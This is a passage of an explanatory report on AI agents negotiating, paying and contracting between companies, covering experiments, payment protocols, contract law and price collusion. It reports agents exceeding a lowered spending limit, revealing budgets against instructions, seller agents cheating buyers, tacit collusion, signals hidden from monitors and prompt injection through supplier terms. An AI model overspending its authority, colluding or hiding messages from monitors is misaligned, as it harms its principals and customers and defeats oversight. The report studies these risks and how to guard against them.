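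Better agents can't avoid this result, because the formulas already describe perfect calculation. Training an agent to be honest isn't enough either, since its principal can give it a false limit to report. A marketplace can reduce the loss by paying a subsidy or by bringing many buyers and sellers together, so that a single trader's bid rarely sets the price. Otherwise some good deals between two companies will fail, so a failed negotiation doesn't by itself show that an agent made a mistake.

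### Stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal

Project Deal, the market for Anthropic's employees, had no formal bargaining rule. A program picked agents at random, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary language without consulting the person it represented. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once for the same 69 people. Only the version that produced the 186 deals led to a real exchange of goods. In that version and one other, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, represented everyone. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

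People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic also compared the prices of 161 items that sold in more than one version. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

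The participants barely noticed the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A company that doesn't know its agent is losing money has no reason to complain or replace it, so a marketplace can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem.

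Some employees told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic controlled for asking price, the effect of the instruction was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave this instruction didn't pay less either.

The participants in Anthropic's study were volunteers who traded small items with colleagues, and Anthropic made both models. The comparison of strong and weak models is still fairly convincing because the models were assigned at random. Some mistakes had nothing to do with bargaining. For example, after an interview of less than ten minutes, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

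### Budgets that exist only in the prompt

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no acceptable deal existed, and the buyer's agent should have walked away.

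Some agents still bought above budget. The rate was 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and 6.3% for GPT-3.5. It was lower for the stronger models, at 2.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, 0.4%, though it also closed relatively few deals. Sellers made the corresponding mistake of selling below cost, in 7.9% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and less than 3% for most other models.

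When agents could afford the retail price, none exceeded its budget, but several paid more than retail. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the buyer's budget early on, the buyer revealed it despite being told to avoid this, and the seller then demanded a price close to it. Discounts also shrank as budgets grew, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the lowest and highest budgets. Part of that gap is probably automatic, since a buyer with a low budget can only afford a product at a large discount.

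Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of unequal agents by comparing 39 purchases that every pairing of models had completed. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, weak models paid 1% to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and accepted 7% to 14% less when selling to it. The choice of the seller's model therefore mattered more than the choice of the buyer's, at least in these cases. The average purchase cost more than $1.4 million, so the percentages probably mostly reflect expensive property.

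These models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o both estimated the wholesale costs and judged when the agents had reached a deal. The budget existed only in the agent's instructions, so a limit enforced outside the model would have stopped the overspending, but not the purchases above the retail price.

### Vendors and patience

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations under alternating offers between agents based on nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product would be. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium, the outcome that perfectly rational negotiators would reach.

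The agents agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before deductions for delay. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium, and the experiment's discounts for each extra round erased 21% to 34% of the gains. Real purchases would rarely lose this much to delay, because two agents can exchange several offers within minutes. Liang and Xu themselves treat the discount as a stress test.

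Weaker models also accepted harmful terms more often. In the lowest of three capability tiers, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero among the flagship models. The flagships took slightly more rounds than the weakest models but captured more of the possible gains.

The stronger model didn't always win the larger share of the gains. Among OpenAI's models, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's flagship kept only 27% when it sold to flagships from other companies. When two flagships from different companies swapped buyer and seller roles, the division shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points. Project Deal compared two models from one developer, so its finding that the stronger agent gets better terms may not hold when the agents come from different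 developers.

Liang and Xu also found that instructions had a large effect. Each prompt in their experiment stated how patient the agent was, and these settings explained 90% of the variation that the design produced in how agents divided the gains. This is compatible with Project Deal's different result, because an instruction to haggle hard mainly changes an agent's manner, while its patience changes how much it should be willing to concede. Project Deal was also small enough to miss a moderate effect.

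A company can therefore tell its agent to bargain as if delay mattered little, even when it needs the goods urgently. In the experiment, both sides knew the stated level of patience. A real supplier would have to guess it, so the instruction might help the buyer less. If both companies give the same instruction, they may simply negotiate for longer.

### The first offer to arrive

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents and place orders. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search returned the right businesses, but their choices became much worse as the number of options grew.

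All the models also tended strongly to accept the first proposal they received. A business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from making a better offer. In a real market, this would encourage suppliers to spend money on speed instead of lower prices. The customers and businesses were simulated, so the size of the effect in actual trade is uncertain.

A marketplace could hold all bids until a deadline and then show them together, much as a Contract Net buyer can wait before awarding an order. This would remove the advantage of speed, but it wouldn't guarantee that an agent compares the bids well.

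### When a program makes the match

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether a better rule can make up for poor negotiation. It studied markets in which participants care who they are matched with and prices don't determine the matches. In one version, five agents represented job seekers and five represented companies with one vacancy each. A set of matches is stable if no job seeker and company would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Without stability, some participants have a reason to break their agreements.

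In the free markets, the agents talked and applied for up to 30 rounds. Under a rule called deferred acceptance, each job seeker's agent submitted a ranked list once, and a program did the rest:

1. Each job seeker applies to the first company on their list.
2. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others.
3. Rejected applicants apply to the next company on their lists, and a company may drop the applicant it holds for a better one.
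4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional matches become final.

Hoshino and colleagues tried each combination of rule, preferences and setting 100 times with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every combination. When the agents negotiated freely with partners chosen at random, the figure never exceeded 60%. The figure was usually higher when job seekers could choose whom to talk to, reaching 99% or 100% in three combinations. Some of the failures therefore came from the random pairing rather than from poor negotiation by the agents.

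Deferred acceptance works because the program finds a stable match for whatever preference lists it receives, so the agents only have to report their preferences truthfully. A job seeker can't gain by lying under this rule, but people often don't realise this. Hoshino and colleagues took their instructions from a human experiment in which only 45% to 55% of participants submitted honest lists, and they report substantially higher rates for the AI agents.

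The agents were more reliable under some rules that reward honesty than under others. When job seekers chose in a random order, each taking the best vacancy left, the result was efficient in at least 99% of trials, meaning that no job seeker could have done better without making another worse off. Under top trading cycles, in which participants in effect swap their priority at one company for a place at another, the result was efficient less than half the time in some sets of job-market trials. Honest lists always produce an efficient result under that rule, so some agents must have misreported their preferences even though they couldn't gain from it. The difference may arise because it is easier for an agent to work out that honesty is the best strategy when it simply picks from what is left.

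Unlike a negotiation to buy servers, this experiment involved no prices, and every agent knew the others' preferences, so the uncertainty that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes didn't arise. A marketplace could use such a program to assign scarce delivery slots, but it would need another rule to set prices.

### Double auctions, one cent at a time

A double auction, the format most stock exchanges use, sets prices by having buyers post bids and sellers post asks, with a trade taking place as soon as a bid meets an ask. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people who knew only their own price limits soon traded close to the price at which supply equals demand. With many traders, a double auction should also largely avoid the loss of mutually beneficial trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite found in bargaining between two parties.

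Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's experiment with AI agents. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had limits between $0.75 and $3.25, chosen so that an ideal market would make six trades per round at around $2.00. There were five rounds of up to 300 turns, and Struski and colleagues ran the market ten times with each of three models. By the last round, the results were:

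| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |

The agents usually improved on the best bid or ask by a single cent. This protects the profit from each trade, but closing a $1.50 gap this way takes 150 turns, half of the round. GPT-5.4 was the slowest to concede and mostly waited until the gap had almost vanished. As a result, many profitable trades never happened. GPT-5.4 mini raised its bids in larger steps when it was buying, which may explain why it produced the best market despite being the smallest model.

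The result for GPT-5.4 mini is surprising because Liang and Xu found that more capable models create more value. Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to measure the effect of model size. A habit that helps one agent protect its margin can also harm a market where every agent has it. The comparison with people is also limited because it relies on one set of results from 1962, which doesn't include a figure for the share of possible gains.

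The rule may be partly at fault. The instructions mentioned a limit on orders but didn't give its size, so the agents couldn't tell when waiting had become risky. A marketplace could show the time remaining, or require each new bid to improve on the last by at least five cents. Struski and colleagues tested neither change. Their result also complicates the search for price collusion, because an uncompetitive price may come from agents that trade badly rather than collude.

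### When the seller knows more than the buyer

A buyer sometimes can't judge what it needs, even after the purchase. Suppose a server fails and the supplier's agent diagnoses the fault. A cheap repair fixes a small fault, but a large one needs an expensive replacement. The supplier can do too little, do too much, or charge for a replacement it never made. Doctors, mechanics and lawyers have the same advantage over their clients.

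Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, created a market like this with agents for four sellers and four buyers, all based on GPT-5.1. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer that stayed out of the market received 1.6. The cheap service cost the seller 2 and the expensive one 6. They compared an unregulated market with two protections. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which service the seller performed and pays the price for that service. Under liability, the seller must solve the problem.

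In theory, verifiability is enough to keep sellers honest. A seller that charges 3 for the cheap service and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 either way, so it has no reason to cheat. Buyers should therefore choose sellers with equal margins on both services.

The buyers' agents apparently looked at the prices but not at the incentives those prices created. When the two sides met only once, sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged an average of 5 for the cheap service and 9 for the expensive one. Their margins on the two were equal, but no buyer dealt with them. Sellers with no stated objective charged 4 and 7, and every buyer chose one of them. Those sellers earned more from the cheap service and intended to use it even for large problems. A buyer could expect to gain only 1, less than the 1.6 it would have received by not buying.

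Liability worked much better in these single encounters. All buyers took part, whatever the sellers' agents had been told to do, because they could rely on getting the problem solved. Selfish sellers still overcharged, though. In the unregulated market, almost no buyer took part unless the sellers' agents had been told to maximise the combined payoff of both sides.

Erlei and Meub then had the agents interact for 16 rounds, but did not test liability again. Competition pushed prices down and most buyers entered the market, but selfish sellers and those with no stated objective continued to cheat. In markets where buyers couldn't recognise individual sellers and sellers had no stated objective, verifiability reduced the share of possible gains that was realised from 47% to 9%. In an earlier experiment with people, verifiability had raised that share from 13% to 34%.

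Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had no consistent benefit either. In the unregulated market, recognition increased total income when sellers had no stated objective and reduced it when they were told to be selfish. Buyers often returned to a seller that had cheated them if its price was low. Each active seller in the AI markets served about three of the four buyers on average, compared with about 1.5 in the human experiment, so one popular seller's good behaviour would matter more.

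Changing the sellers' instructions had the largest effect. Sellers that Erlei and Meub told to care only about fairness left large problems unsolved in less than 5% of cases, and their markets achieved 75% to 89% of the possible gains. But buyers cannot write or inspect their suppliers' instructions. Sellers told to maximise the combined payoff also lost money over the 16 rounds in the unregulated market. These results come from a single model, and another might respond differently.

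### What a better rule can repair

The most successful rules took a difficult decision away from the agents. Deferred acceptance left the matching to a program, and liability prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved. Liability worked so well partly because the simulation enforced it perfectly. Outside the simulation, a buyer would have to prove that the seller failed, and someone would have to make the seller pay.

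Software could also block contracts that lose money, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. They deliberately ran their experiment without such checks and without human approval before a deal becomes final. Their figure of 19.2% therefore shows how often weak models would need a check, but the experiment didn't test how well one would work.

Rules were less reliable when they depended on agents to draw the right conclusion. Verifiability failed because buyers ignored the sellers' margins, reputation failed because buyers didn't punish cheating, and the double auction failed at least partly because traders waited too long. A rule that works for people may not work for agents, so a marketplace should test it with the models its members use, and test it again when they change models.

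Unequal results between agents came mainly from the models and their instructions, and none of these rules reliably removed them. When Liang and Xu limited agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, but gains shifted towards the seller with Google's stronger models. Using the same model on both sides didn't ensure an even split either. Buyers then received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

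## Turning an agent's agreement into a binding commitment

Once the agents have agreed on 12 servers at $1,400 each, the supplier wants assurance of payment before it ships, and the buyer wants assurance that its agent still had permission to spend the money. The purchase that Reid and colleagues describe went wrong here because the buyer had cut its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the talks and the agent didn't recheck it.

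### Four chances to stop the order

Suppose the company grants the $20,000 limit on Monday and corrects it on Wednesday, and the agents agree on a total of $16,800 on Thursday. Four safeguards could still stop the order:

| Safeguard | When it acts | What stops the order | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh authority check | Just before the agent accepts | Software compares $16,800 with the current $10,000 limit | The software reads an old copy of the limit |
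| Structured restatement of terms | Before either side commits | The buyer's staff or software see the total and object | Nobody compares the total with the limit |
| Human approval | Before the agent accepts an order above a threshold | A manager who knows about the correction refuses | The threshold is above $16,800, or the manager approves out of habit |
| Clearance period | After the agreement, before it takes effect | The buyer's staff cancel in time | Nobody looks at the order until the period is over |

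The fresh check suits this case best because the correct limit was already in the buyer's system on Thursday and the check doesn't depend on a person's attention. But the check and the acceptance have to happen as one step, as with the shared spending counter. Otherwise, a manager could lower the limit between them.

A restatement of terms is better at catching conflicting interpretations than amounts over a limit. Both agents would have restated $16,800 correctly, so the restatement would help only if someone at the buyer compared that amount with the limit. But a restatement with precise fields can expose the two companies' different readings of "deadline" before anyone ships.

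A clearance period shifts some of the cost to the supplier. During it, the supplier has to hold 12 servers it could sell to someone else, and the buyer can keep looking for a lower price and cancel if it finds one. Suppliers may respond with higher prices or a cancellation fee. A marketplace could allow cancellation only when an agent exceeded its authority, but then someone has to verify that it did. Reid and colleagues suggest cancellation periods for high-value commitments, which seems sensible, since few suppliers would accept one on a $40 cable.

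### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give merchants proof that a customer had authorised an agent's purchase. In the first version, as IBM described it, a customer's request for white shoes became a signed "intent mandate". When the agent found a pair, the customer approved it and signed a "cart mandate" for the exact item and price, and payment followed. A customer who wanted the agent to buy without being present to approve the purchase put price limits and other conditions in the intent mandate, and the agent later generated the cart mandate itself.

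AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the version in use in August 2026, uses different names and a stricter structure. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the amount and the account. Either can be "open", setting conditions for a future purchase, or "closed", authorising one particular purchase. The merchant sees the checkout mandate and the payment companies see the payment mandate, so the customer's bank doesn't need to see the list of goods.

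If the customer is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout with its items and prices.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the purchase to the customer. The customer confirms it, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, so nobody can use them for a different purchase.
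4. The customer's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the cart, and its payment processor verifies the payment mandate. Each returns a signed receipt.

A customer who will be absent signs open mandates in advance. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent may buy a particular pair of shoes from one merchant for at most $200, and the permission expires after an hour. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief can't use them without the matching secret key. When the agent finds the shoes for $199, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies then check the purchase against the customer's conditions. If the merchant's software can't evaluate a condition,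 the check fails, and the merchant can ask the customer to come back and approve the purchase.

AP2 would not by itself have prevented the $16,800 order. It requires checks of the signatures, values and conditions, but not of whether the customer has since withdrawn the mandate. An open mandate for up to $20,000, signed on Monday, would still pass on Thursday. AP2 would even give the supplier better evidence: a signed statement in which the buyer authorised the amount.

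The documentation recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, but a four-day negotiation needs a four-day mandate unless someone renews a shorter one. The buyer could renew the mandate every morning, which would give its staff a daily chance to notice the wrong limit. Or it could have its credential provider look up the current limit before releasing each payment token. The mandates' underlying format also allows a field that points to a list of withdrawn credentials, though AP2 doesn't require it.

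### What a signed mandate leaves open

If a manager tells the agent to "get some decent servers for the new office", the agent has to turn this into product numbers, permitted merchants and a maximum price before the trusted surface can show the manager anything to sign. If the agent picks a model with too little memory and the manager doesn't notice, the signature will still be valid even though the servers are useless. The signature proves only that the manager approved the list.

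AP2 tries to reduce this risk by having the agent repeat its understanding of the task to the customer. A merchant can also require confirmation when a request isn't for a specific product. Both measures work only if the customer reads the text, and people who delegate their shopping to save time probably don't read very carefully.

AP2's standard conditions cover merchants, products, quantities, amounts and payment dates, but not delivery dates or warranties. A company can define its own condition, such as "arrives by 20 November", but a supplier whose software doesn't recognise it must treat the check as failed. AP2 therefore suits purchases from a fixed catalogue better than negotiated procurement, where the agents may trade a later delivery for a discount.

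AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so it uses the conditions to limit the loss. A hijacked agent can still choose the worst permitted product, but it can't send the money to a merchant outside the list.

An agent might also try to use one open mandate with two merchants at once. AP2 forbids this until the first merchant has rejected the purchase, and relies on ordinary software around the agent's model to follow the rule. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. For repeated purchases, a customer can set a total budget, which somebody then has to track. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but its example of a budget is in dollars, so software that treats both alike would be wrong by a factor of 100.

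Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, lets a merchant distinguish an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot. The agent signs its web requests with HTTP Message Signatures, the method that Web Bot Auth uses for crawlers, and the merchant checks the signature against the keys of agents that Visa has approved. The request also indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. However, the signature doesn't prove which goods the customer has permitted the agent to buy. AP2 leaves others to decide which agents to trust, so a merchant could reasonably use both protocols.

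The Legal Context Protocol, a newer standard for recording contract terms, classes AP2, Visa's scheme and a similar one from Mastercard as authorisation systems that don't cover merchants' terms, mutual agreement or disputes. This is only partly right about AP2. The merchant and the customer both sign for the same checkout, which is at least good evidence of mutual agreement, and the checkout in AP2's example includes one of the merchant's terms, a 30-day return policy. But AP2 does leave disputes to others to handle.

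### Escrow and smart contracts

A mandate shows that the buyer agreed to pay, but the supplier may still worry about getting paid, and the buyer may worry about receiving the servers. In escrow, a third party holds the $16,800 and releases it to the supplier after delivery. The escrow service needs a rule for what counts as delivery and a way to settle disputes, for example if the buyer reports that two of the 12 servers don't work.

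A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed conditions, can do part of this job. For example, the buyer's agent deposits $16,800. The program pays the supplier if the carrier confirms delivery by 20 November and otherwise returns the money. Neither company can stop the payment once the condition is met, unless the code allows it.

The program can't detect a delivery at a loading dock, so it depends on an "oracle", a service that reports outside events to the blockchain. A carrier's confirmation may show that 12 boxes arrived, but not that they contain working servers. Smart contracts are better suited to exchanging two digital assets, because the program can transfer both at once or neither.

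Automatic enforcement would have made the buyer's mistake harder to correct. If the agent had deposited $16,800 under the old limit, the program would have treated the money like any other deposit. The authority check therefore has to come before the deposit, or the code has to include a clearance period in which the buyer can take the money back. Escrow also ties up cash and incurs fees, so it is unattractive for small purchases between companies that trust each other. The Legal Context Protocol likewise bases the choice between escrow, reputation and dispute resolution on the transaction's value, the trust between the parties and the cost of recourse.

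### Programs that read each other

Some promises are conditional on what the other side does. Suppose the buyer can pay in full or invent a complaint to withhold part of the price, and the supplier can test the servers or skip the test. Each must decide before it learns what the other has done. The table shows what each would gain, with the buyer's gain first:

| | Supplier honours the deal | Supplier cheats |
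|---|---|---|
| **Buyer honours the deal** | $300, $300 | $0, $500 |
| **Buyer cheats** | $500, $0 | $100, $100 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the supplier honours the deal, the buyer earns $300 by honouring it too and $500 by cheating. If the supplier cheats, the buyer earns nothing by honouring the deal and $100 by cheating. The supplier faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and earn $100 each, although both would earn $300 if they both honoured the deal.

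Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how a conditional commitment can change this outcome. Each company submits a program that will act for it, and each program can read the text of both. Suppose both companies submit the same program, which honours the deal if the two programs are identical and cheats otherwise. Each company then gets $300. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other company's program would then cheat and leave it with at most $100.

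One extra space in a program would make the comparison fail. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program in 2019. With a small probability, say 5%, it honours the deal outright. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other until one honours the deal without simulating the other, and then every earlier step copies that answer. A program that always cheats would gain only $120 on average against this one ($500 in 5% of cases and $100 in the rest).

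Both designs require each side to see the program that will make the decision, but under A2A an agent's model, instructions and plan stay hidden from its counterparty. Publishing the instructions wouldn't be enough, because the supplier would also need proof that the buyer's agent was running them, that nobody could replace them before the decision, and that the model would follow them. Two copies of a language model with identical instructions can also behave differently, because their output is partly random and depends on all their other input.

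Special hardware can certify which program a computer is running, but not that a large model will behave as its principal promised. A more practical option is to take the decision away from the agents by having the two companies write their conditional promises as short, fixed programs, which a neutral platform or a smart contract would run. The companies would lose flexibility, and a company whose program contained its reservation price would have to keep that part secret.

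Commitment can also help one side exploit the other. Suppose the supplier irrevocably submits a program that honours the deal half the time if the buyer's program always honours it, and always cheats otherwise. If the buyer accepts these terms, it gets $150 on average and the supplier gets $400. Refusing would get the buyer at most $100, so it has reason to accept. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain many unequal outcomes, as long as each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

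Being unable to back out also makes threats outside a purchase more believable. An extortionist could set up a program that publishes stolen data unless a company pays by Friday, with no way to call it off. If both sides in a negotiation commit to incompatible demands, they lose a deal that both wanted. A marketplace that offers commitment devices could limit them to promises about members' own deliveries and payments, though a supplier can phrase many threats as promises.

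### When the law holds the principal to the deal

Most commercial deals depend more on contract law than on code. In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, UETA lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because electronic agents took part, provided the law attributes the agents' actions to the party being bound.

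The supplier must therefore show that the acceptance came from the buyer. Under UETA it can use any kind of evidence, including the result of a security procedure such as a signature check. UETA also protects a party that follows an agreed procedure for detecting errors when the other party doesn't. The party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by doing the same. This wouldn't help the buyer in the server case, because the buyer's own check was missing.

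*Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on trade law, published as a template for national laws, contains more detailed rules. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Three of its articles bear directly on the server purchase:

- **Validity (Article 5):** A court can't deny a contract effect solely because no person reviewed the automated system's actions.
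- **Attribution (Article 7):** The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
- **Unexpected actions (Article 8):** The other party can't rely on an action if its user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Countries can leave this article out, and the parties can agree on something else.

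The supplier would probably win under these rules. The buyer had authorised $20,000, so a purchase for $16,800 was foreseeable, and the supplier had no way to know about a correction inside the buyer's own systems. The law on human representatives often leads to the same result, because a company usually can't rely on a private limit if it has let the other side believe that its representative has wider powers. The buyer would have a much better case if its agent had ordered 1,200 servers after a week of messages about buying 12.

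In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a mistake in trades between simpler programs. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to do so. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program and found that he had not been trying to profit from someone else's mistake.

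That approach is hard to apply to an agent based on a language model, because nobody writes its bargaining moves in advance. The supplier's agent might recognise during the talks that the buyer's price contains an extra zero, while none of the supplier's employees see the message. The text of Article 8 does not specify whether the supplier then counts as knowing about the error. If it doesn't count as knowing, a supplier has a reason not to look at its agent's records. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* also anticipates new legal questions about agents' authority, contract formation, and ratification, in which a principal approves an unauthorised deal afterwards.

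Companies that deal with each other regularly can settle these questions by contract instead of waiting for courts. Article 7 lets them choose the attribution procedure, so a framework contract could provide that an acceptance counts as the buyer's only if it comes with a mandate less than an hour old. The fresh authority check would then protect the buyer legally as well as technically, because the supplier couldn't rely on an acceptance without such a mandate. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard clauses for automated contracts between businesses, but it is a working draft from May 2026 that the European Law Institute had not approved.

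### The Legal Context Protocol

A framework contract is impractical for a single purchase from an unknown supplier, and the two companies may later disagree about which terms applied. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitration, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 to record those terms. It works in four steps:

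1. The supplier publishes a file called legal-context.json at a fixed address on its website, with a link to its terms.
2. The buyer's agent downloads the terms and compares their hash with the one the supplier has quoted for the transaction.
3. If the agent accepts the terms, the payment record includes the hash, and each company keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either company can recalculate the hash from its copy and show that it matches the payment record.

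The file can also name the governing jurisdiction and a procedure for disputes. One example from the Legal Context Protocol specifies New York and the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules. The association would benefit if many suppliers copied that example, although the parties can choose another arbitrator.

These steps describe the full version, but Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a pre-launch draft, requires only the link to the terms. The hash, the requirement to accept the terms and the dispute procedure are optional. A supplier can therefore comply and still replace its terms after the sale without leaving a trace in the payment record. A careful buyer should have its software refuse suppliers that provide no hash.

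The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable, even with a hash. It proves which text went with a payment, but a court or an arbitrator still has to decide whether the agent had authority and whether the terms are lawful. The protocol also can't block a payment, so it would have recorded the terms of the $16,800 order without comparing the price with the buyer's limit. And the buyer's agent has to read the terms, which gives a dishonest supplier another place to hide an injected instruction.

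The Legal Context Protocol started with 17 founding contributors, including Google, IBM and Wayfair. The Paypers reported at the launch that developers could already obtain the specification and sample software, but neither that report nor the association's announcement mentions a completed purchase or a dispute that used the protocol. The association cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will be involved in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, but the forecast is about agents in general, and those purchases could take place without the protocol.

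## Collusion, overuse of shared resources and market instability

A valid contract between a buyer and a supplier can be part of a pattern that harms many others. Suppose three suppliers' agents all offer the same server for $1,700, although competition would bring the price down to $1,400. Each agent has proved its identity and stays within its authority, and each contract is enforceable. The buyer's checks don't reveal a problem, because $1,700 is below the buyer's limit and every supplier charges the same.

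Agents can also use up a shared resource, such as a marketplace's delivery slots, even if none takes more than the rules allow. They can destabilise a market by reacting to the same news in the same way at the same time.

### Agreement and tacit collusion

In open collusion, competitors agree on prices, on output or on who gets which customers. Software can carry out such an agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, admitted in a US court that he and his competitors had fixed prices and used pricing algorithms to do it. Using algorithms did not affect his guilt, because people had made the agreement.

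Agents can collude tacitly, without any agreement, by signaling through public prices. One supplier's agent might raise its price for an hour, from $1,400 to $1,700. If the other agents follow, all of them earn more, and if they don't, the first agent returns to $1,400. After a few attempts, each agent has records showing that the others follow both price increases and cuts. A marketplace can't block this signaling, because customers also need to see the prices.

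Agents may also hide signals in messages that look ordinary, so a monitor that reads only the plain meaning can miss a real agreement.

### Why a high price can last

Take two suppliers that each earn 10 a week if both keep the price high and 4 if both compete. A supplier that undercuts the high price earns 18 for one week, after which the other competes for good. Let *δ* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a supplier gives to next week's profit compared with this week's. Keeping the price high is then worth 10/(1 − *δ*) in total, and undercutting is worth 18 + 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Collusion holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which requires

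*δ* ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 4) = 8/14, or about 0.57.

A supplier that undercuts gains 8 once and then loses 6 in every later week, so undercutting is worthwhile only for a supplier that cares little about the future. A patient agent gets a better share when it bargains with one counterparty, but here patience helps sellers overcharge all their customers.

An expected penalty of 3 for each week of collusion reduces the colluding profit to 7 and raises the threshold to 11/14, or about 0.79. With an expected penalty of 6, colluding earns 4, the same as competing, so even a very patient supplier gains nothing from it. The expected penalty is the fine times the chance of having to pay it. If an authority detects collusion in one week out of 20, the fine has to be 120 to make the expected penalty 6.

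These thresholds assume that a supplier pays no penalty in the week it undercuts. If it also had to pay that week, a penalty of 3 would raise the threshold only to 8/11, or about 0.73. The same penalty is therefore more effective when the supplier that undercuts is exempt. Competition authorities use a related idea when they offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition and extends it to sellers that can't always see each other's prices. If the rival notices undercutting with probability *ρ*, the threshold in this example becomes 8/(8 + 6*ρ*). If the rival notices only a quarter of the time, collusion requires a *δ* of at least 0.84. Hiding sellers' prices from their competitors therefore makes collusion harder, but it may also make offers harder for customers to compare.

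Collusion can last when the condition holds, but two patient suppliers could also compete every week. Experiments are needed to show whether AI agents end up charging the high price.

### Petrol stations and language models

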